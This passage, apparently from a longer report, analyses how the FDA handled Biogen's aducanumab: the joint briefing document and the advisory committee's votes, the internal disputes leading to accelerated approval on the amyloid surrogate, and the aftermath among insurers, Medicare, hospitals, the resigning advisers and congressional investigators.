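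Biogen and the FDA's neurology office exchanged drafts of the briefing document for months, so the company could read the FDA's responses before the committee did. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the FDA had written from the agency's response into the preceding Biogen section. The committee therefore received it as Biogen's position, with the FDA's comments underneath. A regulator's agreement with a company is informative because the two are supposed to reach their views separately, and readers of this document couldn't tell where they had.

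The statisticians didn't know there would be a joint document until they received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The neurology office and Biogen had been working on it for at least a month. The neurology reviewers said they made several changes in response to the statisticians' comments, but Public Citizen found no hint of Massie's criticisms in the FDA's parts of the main text.

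The neuroscience office said it hadn't understood how deep the disagreement was until Massie's review arrived, about ten days before the committee's materials were due. The statisticians said they had raised the same issues in earlier meetings with Biogen. FDA policy was to take such disputes to senior managers, up to the director of the drug center if necessary, but this one stopped well short of that level. The agency had committed to finishing its review by December, and both Krudys and Massie thought postponing the committee meeting would have been very difficult.

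The internal review concluded that the joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance". The document didn't appear to give the two divisions' views equal weight, and its opening part arguably favored approval. The review recommended using joint documents only when the FDA has a single view of the data.

The review put much of the blame on the tight schedule and confusion about who was responsible for what. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The statisticians said that at a meeting in July 2020, long before the final rush, the head of the neuroscience office told them to focus on EMERGE and said they didn't have to review ENGAGE. They reviewed it anyway because they thought their job was to assess all the evidence.

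Biogen's stock rose 44% when the FDA released the document, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*. Citeline's preview of the meeting, *Aducanumab's Big Day Arrives*, suggested that the FDA might be ready to approve the drug with or without its advisers' support.

### The wording of the questions

The FDA's list of questions began with a paragraph on the legal standard, including when one large trial can replace the usual two. Such a trial would typically show consistent effects on several outcomes, and imaging results could add support. That description closely matches how the neurology office saw EMERGE. The paragraph didn't cover what to do when a second trial with the same design finds no effect.

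The committee then discussed and voted on four questions, which are shortened here:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, "viewed independently and without regard for" ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug is effective? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, the small early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic (biological) effect on the disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
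| In light of all this and the exploratory analyses, is it reasonable to consider EMERGE as primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The request to ignore ENGAGE can be defended as a way to divide a hard judgment into steps. A panel can first ask whether the positive trial, EMERGE, would be convincing on its own, and then whether the negative one changes that. If EMERGE had been weak by itself, nobody would have needed to explain ENGAGE. The FDA did bring ENGAGE back in the discussion before the final vote.

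But how surprising a positive trial is depends on how many trials there were. EMERGE's main result had a p-value of 0.012. If a useless drug goes through two trials, the chance that at least one of them produces a p-value that low is

1 − (1 − 0.012)² ≈ 0.024,

or twice as high. Scott Emerson, the committee's biostatistician, raised exactly this at the meeting and asked whether Dunn had been thinking of 0.012 or 0.024 when he called the evidence persuasive. Even 0.024 allows only for picking the better of two trials, and not for how badly the other one went. Massie's review had warned that if someone takes the better of two studies and treats it as the only one, the resulting estimate is "most likely biased and misleading". The committee had this warning in its papers when the FDA asked it to do just that.

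The final question also had problems. It is 53 words long, with 33 before "is it reasonable". It opens with "the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", although the committee had not yet accepted that those analyses provided any understanding. The FDA's own voting guidance recommends few qualifiers and no leading language. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because members voted on the positive trial, the supportive trial and the biological effect before they formally discussed the negative trial. Someone who had voted yes three times might have found it awkward to vote no at the end.

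Several members objected. Gold said he had serious issues with "how you can divorce the two studies from each other". Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University, said the FDA was foisting an artificial discussion on the committee. Emerson was willing to discuss EMERGE's numbers alone, but said members could never ignore that Biogen had run ENGAGE.

### Why members voted no

Budd Haeberlein presented Biogen's case for about 40 minutes, and Dunn then spoke for almost 50. He said that the evidence supporting approval "appears strong" and that EMERGE on its own "would appear to be a home run". The FDA had posted a recorded talk by Massie online two days before the meeting, but he didn't get to present at the meeting. According to Public Citizen, Dunn never mentioned Massie's critique.

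On EMERGE, Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard expert on drug regulation, thought it strange to rely on half or two thirds of a study. He also objected to describing the benefit as a percentage when the difference was about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. Perlmutter worried that side effects had revealed who was on the drug, and that the results changed when analysts included or excluded a few patients. Medical Xpress (2020) reported his broader objection that approval on weak data risked "delaying good, effective treatments", which he considered a much greater danger than making patients wait.

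Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, couldn't understand how the FDA had reached its conclusion after its own statistician had argued so convincingly against it. He compared the agency's materials to a television with the sound and picture out of sync.

Emerson pointed out that Biogen would not have started the two large trials if PRIME, the early one, had been completely negative, so encouraging results from PRIME were to be expected whether or not the drug worked. He added that a small trial can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so the small trials that succeed tend to overestimate it. Kesselheim noticed that the timing also conflicted, since PRIME seemed to show a benefit after 54 weeks while the high dose in EMERGE had no apparent effect at 50 weeks.

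The vote on the biological effect was the most favorable and the hardest to interpret. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that members mostly accepted that aducanumab reduces amyloid. But the FDA had asked about the disease process as a whole, and the discussion before the vote also covered tau and damage to nerve cells. John Duda, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, found the amyloid effect fairly compelling but said a number of members were troubled by the lack of an association between the scans and the CDR-SB. A member could have voted "uncertain" for any of these reasons. If the only options had been yes and no, the majority might have gone either way.

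Before the final vote, Emerson said the FDA had begun by assuming that the drug worked and then asked why ENGAGE was negative. Researchers usually begin by assuming that a drug doesn't work and ask whether the results fit that assumption. Duda complained that the clinical review had never addressed Massie's criticisms.

Emerson was also the most outspoken about the presentation, which he called "terrifically one-sided". He said the FDA had given members conclusions instead of results and had let the time for their questions run out. Alexander suggested that the FDA and the sponsor write separate documents in future, or that the FDA at least write first and let the sponsor comment. At least three members thanked Massie by name in their closing remarks.

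The one-sided briefing failed to win the panel over and may have backfired. One reason it failed is that the package included Massie's review. According to Alzforum, members had read it and found it convincing. If the FDA had settled its internal dispute beforehand and sent the committee a single agency position, members would have had far less to base their objections on. Emerson might have found some of the statistical problems himself, but probably not all of them from a company's summary.

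Some people thought the panel had gone too far. Budd Haeberlein said it had "disregarded clinical evidence and patient experience". Paul Aisen, an Alzheimer's researcher and co-author of Biogen's main paper on the trials, found the tone dismissive. Pink Sheet's *Flaws Of 'Virtual' Advisory Committees Highlighted At Aducanumab Panel* quotes Robert Temple, a senior official in the FDA's drug center, who worried more generally about online meetings because "it matters when people are in the room".

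The format and the members' irritation may have made the meeting harsher, but they probably didn't decide the votes. Alzforum surveyed 21 Alzheimer's researchers, none of whom had spent a day answering the FDA's questions. Eighteen said the agency needed more data before approving the drug, and two were unsure.

The committee also gave advice outside its votes. Patients and relatives had testified that trial participants remained stable on the drug and declined when they had to stop. Emerson proposed testing this with a randomized withdrawal trial. Everyone would start on aducanumab, those who didn't benefit would leave, and some of the rest would switch to a placebo without knowing it. If those patients then declined faster than the ones who stayed on aducanumab, that would be evidence that the drug had been helping. The design would also keep patients' time on placebo short.

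### What the panel never voted on

None of the four questions was whether the FDA should approve the drug. Reports often described the result as a vote against approval, which is a fair but imprecise inference. In the last vote, the committee rejected EMERGE as the main evidence of clinical benefit. Biogen had no other trial that could fill that role, so little remained to support ordinary approval. But the committee didn't vote on whether the drug's benefits outweighed the risk of brain swelling, or on which patients should receive it if the FDA approved it.

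The FDA also never asked the panel about accelerated approval, although its staff had listed that option in June 2019. The vote on the biological effect came close to covering whether aducanumab reduced amyloid, but no vote covered whether that reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients. The FDA had asked the eteplirsen committee that kind of question in 2016.

Dunn correctly wrote in his memo to the committee's chair that accelerated approval was "not directly discussed" at the meeting because the focus was on clinical benefit, but the FDA had chosen that focus.

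The FDA could have called the committee back to vote on this question, but it didn't, and it's hard to say how the vote would have gone. Perlmutter and Duda had both raised the weak link between plaque and symptoms, which suggests the question would have met resistance. But "reasonably likely" is a lower bar than the "strong evidence" the FDA had asked about, and members who thought the drug promising but unproven might have voted yes.

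## How the FDA approved aducanumab after the vote

The FDA approved aducanumab seven months after the panel's vote. For the first five months, its staff were still considering ordinary approval, on the grounds that the drug slowed patients' decline. They turned to accelerated approval, which relied on the drug's removal of plaque, only after a council of senior FDA officials, like the panel, found the evidence of clinical benefit too weak.

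### The months after the meeting

The FDA originally had until 7 March 2021 to decide. In January it moved the deadline to 7 June because Biogen had sent further data and analyses at the agency's request, according to NeurologyLive. The advisory committee did not see this material.

On 30 March three panel members, Caleb Alexander, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim, repeated their objections in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*, they noted that when the FDA has approved drugs on a single pivotal trial, the p-value has typically been below 0.01, whereas EMERGE's was above 0.02 after Emerson's adjustment for the second trial. They thought analyses done after the fact could suggest what to test in the next trial but shouldn't be the basis for approval. NeurologyLive quoted their conclusion that there was "no persuasive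 evidence to support approval of aducanumab at this time". Two other members, Madhav Thambisetty and Joel Perlmutter, told Alzforum they agreed with the article.

FDA staff knew about these objections. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, cited the article in his review and acknowledged that the committee had largely endorsed the statisticians' analysis. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reported that reviewers made an extensive effort to dispute the panel's criticisms. The FDA answered its advisers, but in internal documents that they could read only after the approval.

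### The council meetings

The Medical Policy and Program Review Council is a group of senior officials who advise the FDA's drug center on difficult decisions. On 31 March and 7 April, it discussed whether to approve aducanumab on the evidence that the drug worked. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce released the minutes in 2022. The minutes list 15 members besides the project manager, but mostly don't attach names to their opinions.

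Krudys and the clinical pharmacologists made much the same case for approval as before. The statisticians criticized the simulations that had put the chance of a useless drug producing the overall results at close to zero. They said the pharmacologists and Biogen had redefined a false positive after seeing the data and left out several patterns of results that should have counted as false positives. They also said the new definition could make the evidence look stronger than it was. Suppose a useless drug has a 1% chance of matching the result on the main outcome, and a 50% chance of matching the result on an unrelated outcome where the real drug showed no effect. Its chance of matching both is 0.5%, even though the second outcome adds no evidence.

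The statisticians also noted that among patients who joined EMERGE after the dose increase, those on the low dose did better on the CDR-SB than those on the high dose, and that in ENGAGE the two doses did about equally well after the increase. Neither result fits easily with Biogen's explanation that ENGAGE failed because too few patients got the full dose.

They also estimated how much of the clinical benefit in EMERGE could have come from plaque loss. The share was lower for the high dose than for the low dose, and the high dose's confidence interval included zero. The pharmacologists again defended comparing groups instead of individual patients, citing drugs that affect heart rhythm as a case where individual comparisons mislead.

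Council members agreed that EMERGE was positive and ENGAGE negative. Some thought ENGAGE didn't really contradict EMERGE, and one judged that the whole program had provided substantial evidence. Most disagreed and recommended a third trial. One member objected to using PRIME as confirmation because accepting it would be "tantamount to rewriting the level-of-evidence standard". Emerson had given much the same reason at the panel.

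Members also disagreed about whether approving a useless drug would do more harm than rejecting a useful one. One argued that it would, since millions of people might take the drug and some would suffer brain swelling. A senior official replied that patients with an irreversible disease were willing to accept some uncertainty, and suggested accelerated approval with a later trial to confirm the benefit. The council didn't discuss this further because nobody had presented accelerated approval to it as an option.

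Some press coverage got this wrong. Advisory Board (2021), for example, reported that the council had found the drug's effect on plaque sufficient for accelerated approval. The mistake was easy to make because Dunn's memorandum explaining the decision moves straight from the council meetings to the case for accelerated approval. Dunn mentions that the council heard "many different perspectives" but not that most members thought the evidence of clinical benefit fell short.

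The council's reaction also makes it harder to blame the panel's vote on an awkward online meeting or leading questions. A group of FDA insiders heard the clinical reviewer and the pharmacologists in full and mostly came to the same conclusion about clinical benefit. (The two opinions weren't independent, since the council met after the panel had voted.)

### Three weeks in April

The FDA had considered aducanumab for ordinary approval for nine months before it turned to accelerated approval. It had listed accelerated approval as an option in June 2019, but according to the House committees' staff, serious discussion of it began only after the second council meeting. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the drug center, then asked for a briefing at which to make a decision.

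At that briefing, on 26 April, the neuroscience office and Peter Stein's Office of New Drugs proposed accelerated approval. Cavazzoni supported it, as did Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for biologics, and Richard Pazdur, the head of its cancer center. The directors of clinical pharmacology and medical policy also supported it. Shahvree Buckman-Garner, who oversaw both the pharmacologists and the statisticians, said she understood the arguments on each side. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, dissented because she believed the evidence was insufficient for accelerated approval "or any other type of approval".

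Four of the officials who backed the proposal had been on the council: Cavazzoni, Stein, Issam Zineh of clinical pharmacology and Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay of medical policy. Someone could reject ordinary approval and still think a surrogate endpoint was good enough for accelerated approval, so they hadn't necessarily changed their minds.

On 28 April, three weeks after the second council meeting, FDA officials told Biogen they were considering this route. The agency approved aducanumab on 7 June. In a memo quoted in MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm*, Cavazzoni wrote that she disagreed with the statisticians' recommendation. She later told her staff that scientific dissent "should be celebrated", according to The Hospitalist.

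The panel probably influenced the form of the decision. Krudys and the pharmacologists had recommended ordinary approval, which wouldn't have depended on another trial, but Biogen got an approval that did. Dunn wrote in a memo to the committee's chair that the panel's discussion of the conflicting trials helped lead officials back to the accelerated route. But the timing suggests that the council's opposition mattered more, and the two influences are hard to separate because the council already knew how the panel had voted.

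The health department's inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three of them, including aducanumab and eteplirsen, the Duchenne drug. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* reports that the FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisory committees.

### The FDA's case

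Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) made the agency's best public argument in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They said they agreed with the advisory committee that the trials didn't convincingly demonstrate a clinical benefit on their own. But they thought that EMERGE strongly suggested one and that PRIME supported it. All three trials had also clearly shown that the drug removed plaque.

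They argued that Congress created accelerated approval for cases with this kind of uncertainty, which is why the law requires only a "reasonably likely" benefit. The law also requires the FDA to consider how serious the disease is and whether patients have alternatives. The existing Alzheimer's drugs only eased symptoms, and many patients had told the agency they would accept some uncertainty for earlier access.

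Waiting for another trial also risked harming patients. Stein wrote that it would delay any approval by several years, during which patients "could suffer irreversible loss of brain neurons", as quoted in Fox Business' *FDA approved Biogen Alzheimer's drug despite some staff concerns*. If the drug worked, approval would come too late for some patients, who would have progressed past the stage at which it could help them.

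Dunn's longer memorandum gives six reasons to expect that removing plaque would help patients:

1. Plaque is a defining feature of Alzheimer's disease, and some inherited forms of the disease come from mutations that affect amyloid.
2. Across the three trials, groups that lost more plaque tended to decline less, except for the high-dose group in ENGAGE.
3. EMERGE and PRIME both found less clinical decline along with less plaque.
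4. Data from six other antibody programs fitted the same pattern.
5. Aducanumab also reduced markers of tau and nerve damage, which are thought to come later in the disease.
6. In a follow-up study of EMERGE patients, those whose scans had fallen below the usual threshold for plaque seemed more stable.

The second, third, fifth and sixth reasons all come from aducanumab's own trials. The third is essentially the clinical result that officials had just judged inadequate. Using it again isn't necessarily circular, since "reasonably likely" is a lower standard and the same evidence could meet it without meeting the higher one. But this overlap means the surrogate added less new information than a list of six reasons suggests. The sixth reason is also weak because nobody randomized patients to reach the threshold, and those who reached it may have differed in other ways.

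### Using a surrogate after the clinical trials

The FDA usually grants accelerated approval when a surrogate endpoint can be measured years before a clinical outcome. Biogen had already measured the clinical outcome in two large trials. According to Stein, uncertainty usually remains because the clinical studies are still going on, but in this case it remained because the studies "strongly suggested but did not establish benefit".

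Companies whose trials fail often ask the FDA to accept a biomarker from the same trials instead. Dunn agreed that rescuing a failed study this way is typically inappropriate, but he said aducanumab was fundamentally different because it had evidence of clinical benefit and a well-understood biomarker, which failed drugs typically lack.

This argument has some merit. Many drugs that get accelerated approval have no positive randomized trial on a clinical outcome, and aducanumab had one. Even a simple average of the EMERGE and ENGAGE results slightly favors the drug on the main outcome. But unlike a drug with only surrogate data, aducanumab also had a negative clinical trial. ENGAGE directly tested whether removing plaque would slow decline, and it found no slowing on the main outcome. Dunn's memorandum describes the relationship between plaque and decline as holding in every group except,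 "as expected", ENGAGE's high-dose group, but this exception was expected only because everyone already knew the trial's result.

The need for a treatment can justify accepting a drug that is less likely to work, but it doesn't make the drug more likely to work. A useless drug also harms more people as more people take it. At the rates of brain swelling and bleeding seen in the trials, treating a million people would leave about 100,000 with symptoms such as headache or confusion, whether or not the drug slowed their disease.

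### Amyloid's record as a surrogate

The FDA had addressed this surrogate in its 2018 guidance on drugs for early Alzheimer's disease. The agency said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such biomarkers would be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. Three years later, it found that aducanumab had met this same legal test.

FDA officials told the House committees that new data had changed their view. They cited results from aducanumab and two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, whose trials had reported clinical benefit along with reduced plaque. Some of those results appeared after the panel met, including the donanemab results, which Eli Lilly announced in January 2021 and published in March. New evidence is a good reason to abandon old guidance, which isn't binding, but the FDA didn't announce its new position before using it and still hadn't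 revised the guidance by December 2022. BioCentury's *FDA's rationale for amyloid surrogate endpoint sure to spark controversy* (2021) found no clear explanation in the review documents for the change.

Critics also pointed to the many earlier amyloid drugs that had failed. Krudys replied that these drugs differed greatly and that the failures had other possible causes. Some trials had used doses too low, and others had enrolled people without amyloid in their brains or at later stages of the disease. Dunn and colleagues added that the earlier antibodies had removed little or no plaque compared with aducanumab.

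This is a good answer as far as it goes. A drug that leaves plaque in place can't show whether removing it helps, so those failures aren't strong evidence against aducanumab. They aren't strong evidence for it either, though the FDA counted them that way in its comparison of antibodies. A drug that removes no plaque and has no benefit fits a graph in which more removal brings more benefit, but it would also fit if plaque were irrelevant. The argument really depended on the few antibodies that removed a lot of plaque, and in 2021 the only completed late-stage evidence cited from those was EMERGE and ENGAGE, which disagreed. (Later trials of similar drugs gave the surrogate more support, though not consistently.)

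According to BioPharma Dive, the FDA had not published the comparison when it released the first memos on 22 June, so outsiders couldn't check it then.

### What the FDA owed the panel

Dunn told the panel in November that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", as Craven (2021) noted in *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease*. Members therefore had little reason to spend their limited time on whether amyloid would be a good surrogate. The FDA then approved the drug using amyloid as a surrogate, without asking the panel about it.

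The FDA could legally do this. The drug law required only that the responsible official review the panel's conclusions, give notice of a decision or a delay within 90 days, and document the reasons for the decision. The 90 days ended on 4 February 2021, so the January extension may have served as the notice. Dunn's memorandum set out the reasons at length. Dunn also wrote a separate memo to the chair, which these duties did not require. It gave the panel an explanation but no chance to respond before the approval.

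Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, answered critics by pointing out that the panel hadn't voted on accelerated approval. She also suggested that seeing the agency's internal disagreements might have influenced the panel's members, as reported in Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*.

Her first point is correct, but it is also what the critics object to. Her second point is wrong, because the disagreements were about whether the trials showed that the drug worked. The FDA had asked the panel to judge that question, so the disagreements should have influenced its members.

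The FDA had practical reasons not to consult the committee again, since it had already extended its deadline once and a second meeting would probably have caused another delay. But by late April officials had a new legal basis for approval and new data on two other drugs, both of which outside neurologists and statisticians could have assessed. The FDA did reconvene the same committee the next year for a second meeting on the ALS drug AMX0035.

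### A label for all Alzheimer's disease

The FDA first approved aducanumab "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", with no limit on the stage. EMERGE and ENGAGE had enrolled only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia.

The broad label was largely the FDA's idea. In June 2020, when Biogen asked which patients would be most suitable, the agency suggested drafting the label for patients with Alzheimer's disease generally. In May 2021, FDA staff also changed Biogen's proposed wording from "to delay clinical decline" to the broader "treatment". Biogen's own staff had worried that a broad label would go beyond their evidence and damage the company's credibility. But according to an internal document, Biogen had "NO plan to push back", and the House committees' staff found no sign that it had raised these concerns with the FDA.

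The FDA later explained to the committees why it hadn't limited the label to early-stage disease. It saw no reason to think that aducanumab would bind to amyloid only in the early stages. It also expected patients on the drug to keep getting worse, though more slowly, and didn't want them to fall outside the label when they did.

The first reason is mistaken because a drug can bind to amyloid without helping the patient. It is also hard to reconcile with Krudys's explanation of the earlier failures, which was partly that companies had tested their drugs too late in the disease. The second reason is sensible, but it supports letting patients continue treatment, not letting them start it late.

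After doctors and other experts objected, Biogen asked on 30 June for a narrower label, and the FDA approved the change on 7 July (FDA, *Supplement Approval*). The new text kept the original sentence but added that doctors should start treatment in patients at the stages studied in the trials, and that there were no safety or effectiveness data on starting earlier or later (Sandrock, 2021, *An open letter to the Alzheimer's disease community*). The revised indication still didn't mention confirming that a patient had plaque, although the FDA had based its approval on plaque removal. In March 2020, a Biogen product team had recommended including such a test.

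### A trial due in 2029

The FDA required Biogen to complete a randomized confirmatory trial by August 2029 and submit the report by February 2030. When Dunn and colleagues defended the approval in July 2021, Biogen was still planning the trial.

Cavazzoni said the FDA expected the trial to happen "in a timely manner" and could move to take the drug off the market if it failed. But withdrawal wouldn't be automatic.

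The schedule gave Biogen a generous eight years or more to finish one trial, when EMERGE and ENGAGE had enrolled more than 3,200 people and produced most of their data in about three and a half years. A new trial could be harder to fill once patients could get the drug without risking a placebo, which might justify some of the extra time. But the FDA had approved aducanumab early because patients couldn't wait years for an answer. By Dunn's figures, people live an average of four to eight years after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia, so many of those diagnosed in 2021 would die before the trial could show whether the drug had helped them.

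## What followed the approval

The FDA gave Biogen until 2029 to show in a new trial that aducanumab helped patients, but Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, before the trial had finished. Few patients took it. Although the FDA could overrule its advisers, it couldn't make hospitals stock the drug or insurers pay for it, and many hospitals and insurers judged the two earlier trials much as the advisers had.

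### Three resignations

Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University, resigned from the committee on 8 June 2021, the day after the approval. BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval* quotes him as saying he resigned because the FDA had ruled "without further discussion with our advisory committee". He objected mainly to the procedure. The panel had never voted on plaque as a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA had not gone back to consult it before approving the drug.

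David Knopman, who had recused himself from the aducanumab meeting, resigned next. He accepted that the committee was only advisory, but he wrote to the agency that the affair had "made a mockery" of the consultation and that the approval seemed "foreordained". "Foreordained" is probably too strong, since officials changed the legal basis for approval only after their own council had objected. But the minutes of the council's meetings weren't public in June 2021, and an adviser had little reason to think anyone had listened.

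Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard expert on drug regulation, resigned on 10 June in a letter to Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner. He called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". According to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*, he also wrote that the FDA had given the panel different criteria from the ones it later used, and that some of its questions seemed slanted toward approval. This was the second time the agency had relied on a surrogate endpoint to overrule him, after his 2016 vote against eteplirsen, the Duchenne drug. He concluded that the FDA couldn't adequately integrate the committee's advice into its decisions.

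The three members who resigned made up a third of the committee's permanent voting members, according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*. Six remained, including Caleb Alexander, who had criticized the FDA's case as sharply as anyone. Resigning is almost the only sanction an adviser has, and these resignations drew a lot of attention to the decision. They also removed three critics from the committee that would review the next Alzheimer's drugs.

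### Hospitals and the Veterans Health Administration

In mid-June 2021, a neurology practice in Washington, D.C., said it would not recommend aducanumab to any of its patients. A month later, the Cleveland Clinic and New York's Mount Sinai Health System declined to carry it, according to the Inquirer's *Biogen Alzheimer's drug hits roadblocks with some hospitals and insurers* (2021). Mass General Brigham and the University of Michigan also declined.

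On 15 July the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an independent group that assesses the value of drugs, held an expert meeting on aducanumab. The panel voted 15–0 that the evidence didn't show a net health benefit. Like the FDA committee's earlier vote on the same trials, this one was not legally binding.

The US Veterans Health Administration kept the drug off its national list in August, citing weak evidence of meaningful benefit to patients and the drug's known safety risks. According to The Hospitalist, the agency's pharmacy group reviewed the data from both large trials and did not accept plaque removal as a valid measure of meaningful benefit. Citeline's *VA's Aduhelm Restrictions* reports that the agency said price was not the deciding factor.

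The agency did allow exceptions for "highly selected patients" at experienced centers, under conditions stricter than the FDA's label. BioPharma Dive reported that doctors had to confirm plaque with a brain scan, and that the policy recommended testing for the gene linked to brain swelling and advised against treating people on blood thinners.

### Insurers and Medicare

In November 2021, Bloomberg's *Health insurers balk at Biogen's $56,000-a-year Alzheimer's treatment* reported on a survey answered by 25 large insurers. None considered aducanumab "medically necessary", and most classed it as experimental. Health Care Service Corp., with almost 17 million members, explained that "a clinical benefit has not been established", according to BloombergQuint's *Insurers balk at paying for Biogen Alzheimer's treatment*.

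Humana was an exception, agreeing to cover patients who resembled those Biogen said had benefited in the trials (Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers won't pay for Aduhelm until they know it works*). The same article describes a Texas neurologist who was treating about half a dozen people with the drug and had received speaking fees from Biogen. He said his staff could spend five hours seeking case-by-case approval for one patient and rarely got it.

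Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, mattered far more than any private insurer because Biogen expected it to cover more than 85% of the drug's target patients. Outside estimates of the cost to Medicare ranged from $6 billion to $29 billion a year. The program raised its monthly premium for outpatient care by $21.60 for 2022. About half of the increase, roughly $10 a month per member, was to build a reserve for spending on aducanumab, which hardly any members would receive.

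On 7 April 2022, Medicare settled its coverage policy for all anti-amyloid antibodies. It would pay for a drug with accelerated approval only within FDA-approved randomized trials or studies supported by the National Institutes of Health. A drug with ordinary approval could qualify through less restrictive comparative studies. Heidebrink and Paulson report that Medicare received 131 comments on its proposal. About 77 opposed coverage or wanted it tied to further research, and 26 took no clear position, which leaves about 28 in favor.

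Medicare had in effect required what most of the FDA's own council had wanted, another randomized trial before general use. David Holtzman, a neurologist at Washington University, thought this made sense because the evidence of clinical benefit wasn't yet convincing, according to the American Neurological Association's *ANA Past President David Holtzman with Alzheimer's Disease Update*.

### The end of aducanumab

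Biogen had hoped the drug would bring in as much as $18 billion a year at its peak. In December 2021 it cut the price from $56,000 a year to $28,200, starting in January. This was still more than three times the $8,400 that ICER considered the most the drug could be worth, even assuming it worked. Revenue for 2021 was $3 million, equivalent to about 54 patients taking the drug for a year at the original list price.

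After Medicare's decision, Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation. It also ended a study of how the drug performed in ordinary practice, after enrolling 29 people.

In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up aducanumab. It stopped ENVISION, the confirmatory trial, and returned the rights to Neurimmune, which planned a version injected under the skin. The dementia news site Being Patient reported that Biogen gave financial reasons and would stop supplying existing patients in November 2024. Higgins, Wasef and Kwakowsky (2026), in *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*, noted that the FDA still hadn't formally revoked the approval.

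The FDA had justified early approval partly by the promise of a later trial that would settle whether aducanumab worked. But a company has little reason to finish an expensive trial of a drug that sells poorly, and aducanumab sold poorly largely because of the doubts the trial was supposed to resolve.

### Would the trial data have been enough?

The panel's vote may not have caused aducanumab's failure. Payers ended up doing roughly what the vote implied, but they had the same trial data, and their public explanations mostly cite the trials rather than the vote. The Cleveland Clinic said a panel of its own experts had "reviewed all available scientific evidence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai say they won't administer Aduhelm*. Mass General Brigham likewise cited the safety and efficacy data. These statements are only weak evidence against the vote's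 influence, because an institution would probably describe its decision this way even if the vote had swayed it.

The veterans agency's later decision to cover lecanemab, another antibody that removes plaque, is more informative. When the agency agreed to cover it in March 2023 (Alzheimer's Association, *Association Applauds Coverage for Veterans Living with Alzheimer's*, 2023), lecanemab had only accelerated approval and no FDA advisory committee had voted on it, but a large trial had given clearly positive results. So the agency did not need a favorable vote to cover an antibody, and it would quite likely have refused aducanumab even if the committee had not voted against it.

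An overridden negative vote also isn't enough on its own to end a drug's sales. BioSpace reported that eteplirsen was still being sold, for about $750,000 per patient per year, five years after the FDA approved it against its committee's advice. But that committee had been almost evenly split, and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which eteplirsen treats, affects far fewer people than Alzheimer's disease, so insurers had less money at stake.

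There is also some evidence that the vote had influence. Sam Gandy, who directed Mount Sinai's center for cognitive health, said that "the tide turned" when news came of a federal investigation into the FDA's dealings with Biogen. The FDA might not have been investigated just for siding with one group of its reviewers over another, but its public overruling of a nearly unanimous panel, followed by three resignations, was much harder to ignore. This is one doctor's account of one hospital, but it suggests that the vote affected some hospitals indirectly, by making the approval look suspect.

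The meeting also gave outsiders information. The panel's briefing papers, including Tristan Massie's critical statistical review, became public in November 2020, while Biogen didn't publish its main journal article on the trials until 2022. Without a meeting, the law would still have required the FDA to release its reviews within 30 days of approval. But hospitals and insurers would have had weeks rather than months to absorb them, and they wouldn't have had the panel's discussion or the article that three of its members wrote in *JAMA*.

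The drug's price may have made insurers look harder at the evidence, but halving it didn't revive sales. Doctors were also more divided than the panel was in its vote. In July 2021 the investment bank SVB Leerink surveyed 57 neurologists who treated many Alzheimer's patients, and 44% said they would use aducanumab in people with early disease and confirmed plaque.

Medicare and the Department of Veterans Affairs would probably have restricted aducanumab on the trial data alone. The advisory committee's vote seems to have mattered more in the first few months, when hospitals and private insurers had to decide quickly and each could refuse the drug without seeming unreasonable. If the committee had voted 10–0 in favor, the FDA would have cited that vote in its defense, and a hospital that declined the drug would have found its decision much harder to justify.

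### Investigations and changes to the rules

Two House committees opened an investigation into aducanumab's approval and price on 25 June 2021. In July, Woodcock asked for an independent inquiry, and in August the health department's inspector general announced a review of accelerated approval.

The House committees' report, written by Democratic majority staff, came out on 29 December 2022. The accompanying press release, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022), quotes only the two Democratic chairs and uses political phrases such as "corporate greed". But the report's account of the approval draws on more than 500,000 pages of records from the FDA and Biogen, including the FDA's internal review, and much of it doesn't depend on the staff's opinions.

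Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce recommended that the FDA record all its substantive dealings with sponsors, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. The rules would cover when the agency may use a joint document, how closely it may work with the company and how far its own reviewers must agree first. The staff also wanted companies to tell the agency about their own scientists' doubts about safety or effectiveness, since Biogen had not disclosed its doubts about the broad label.

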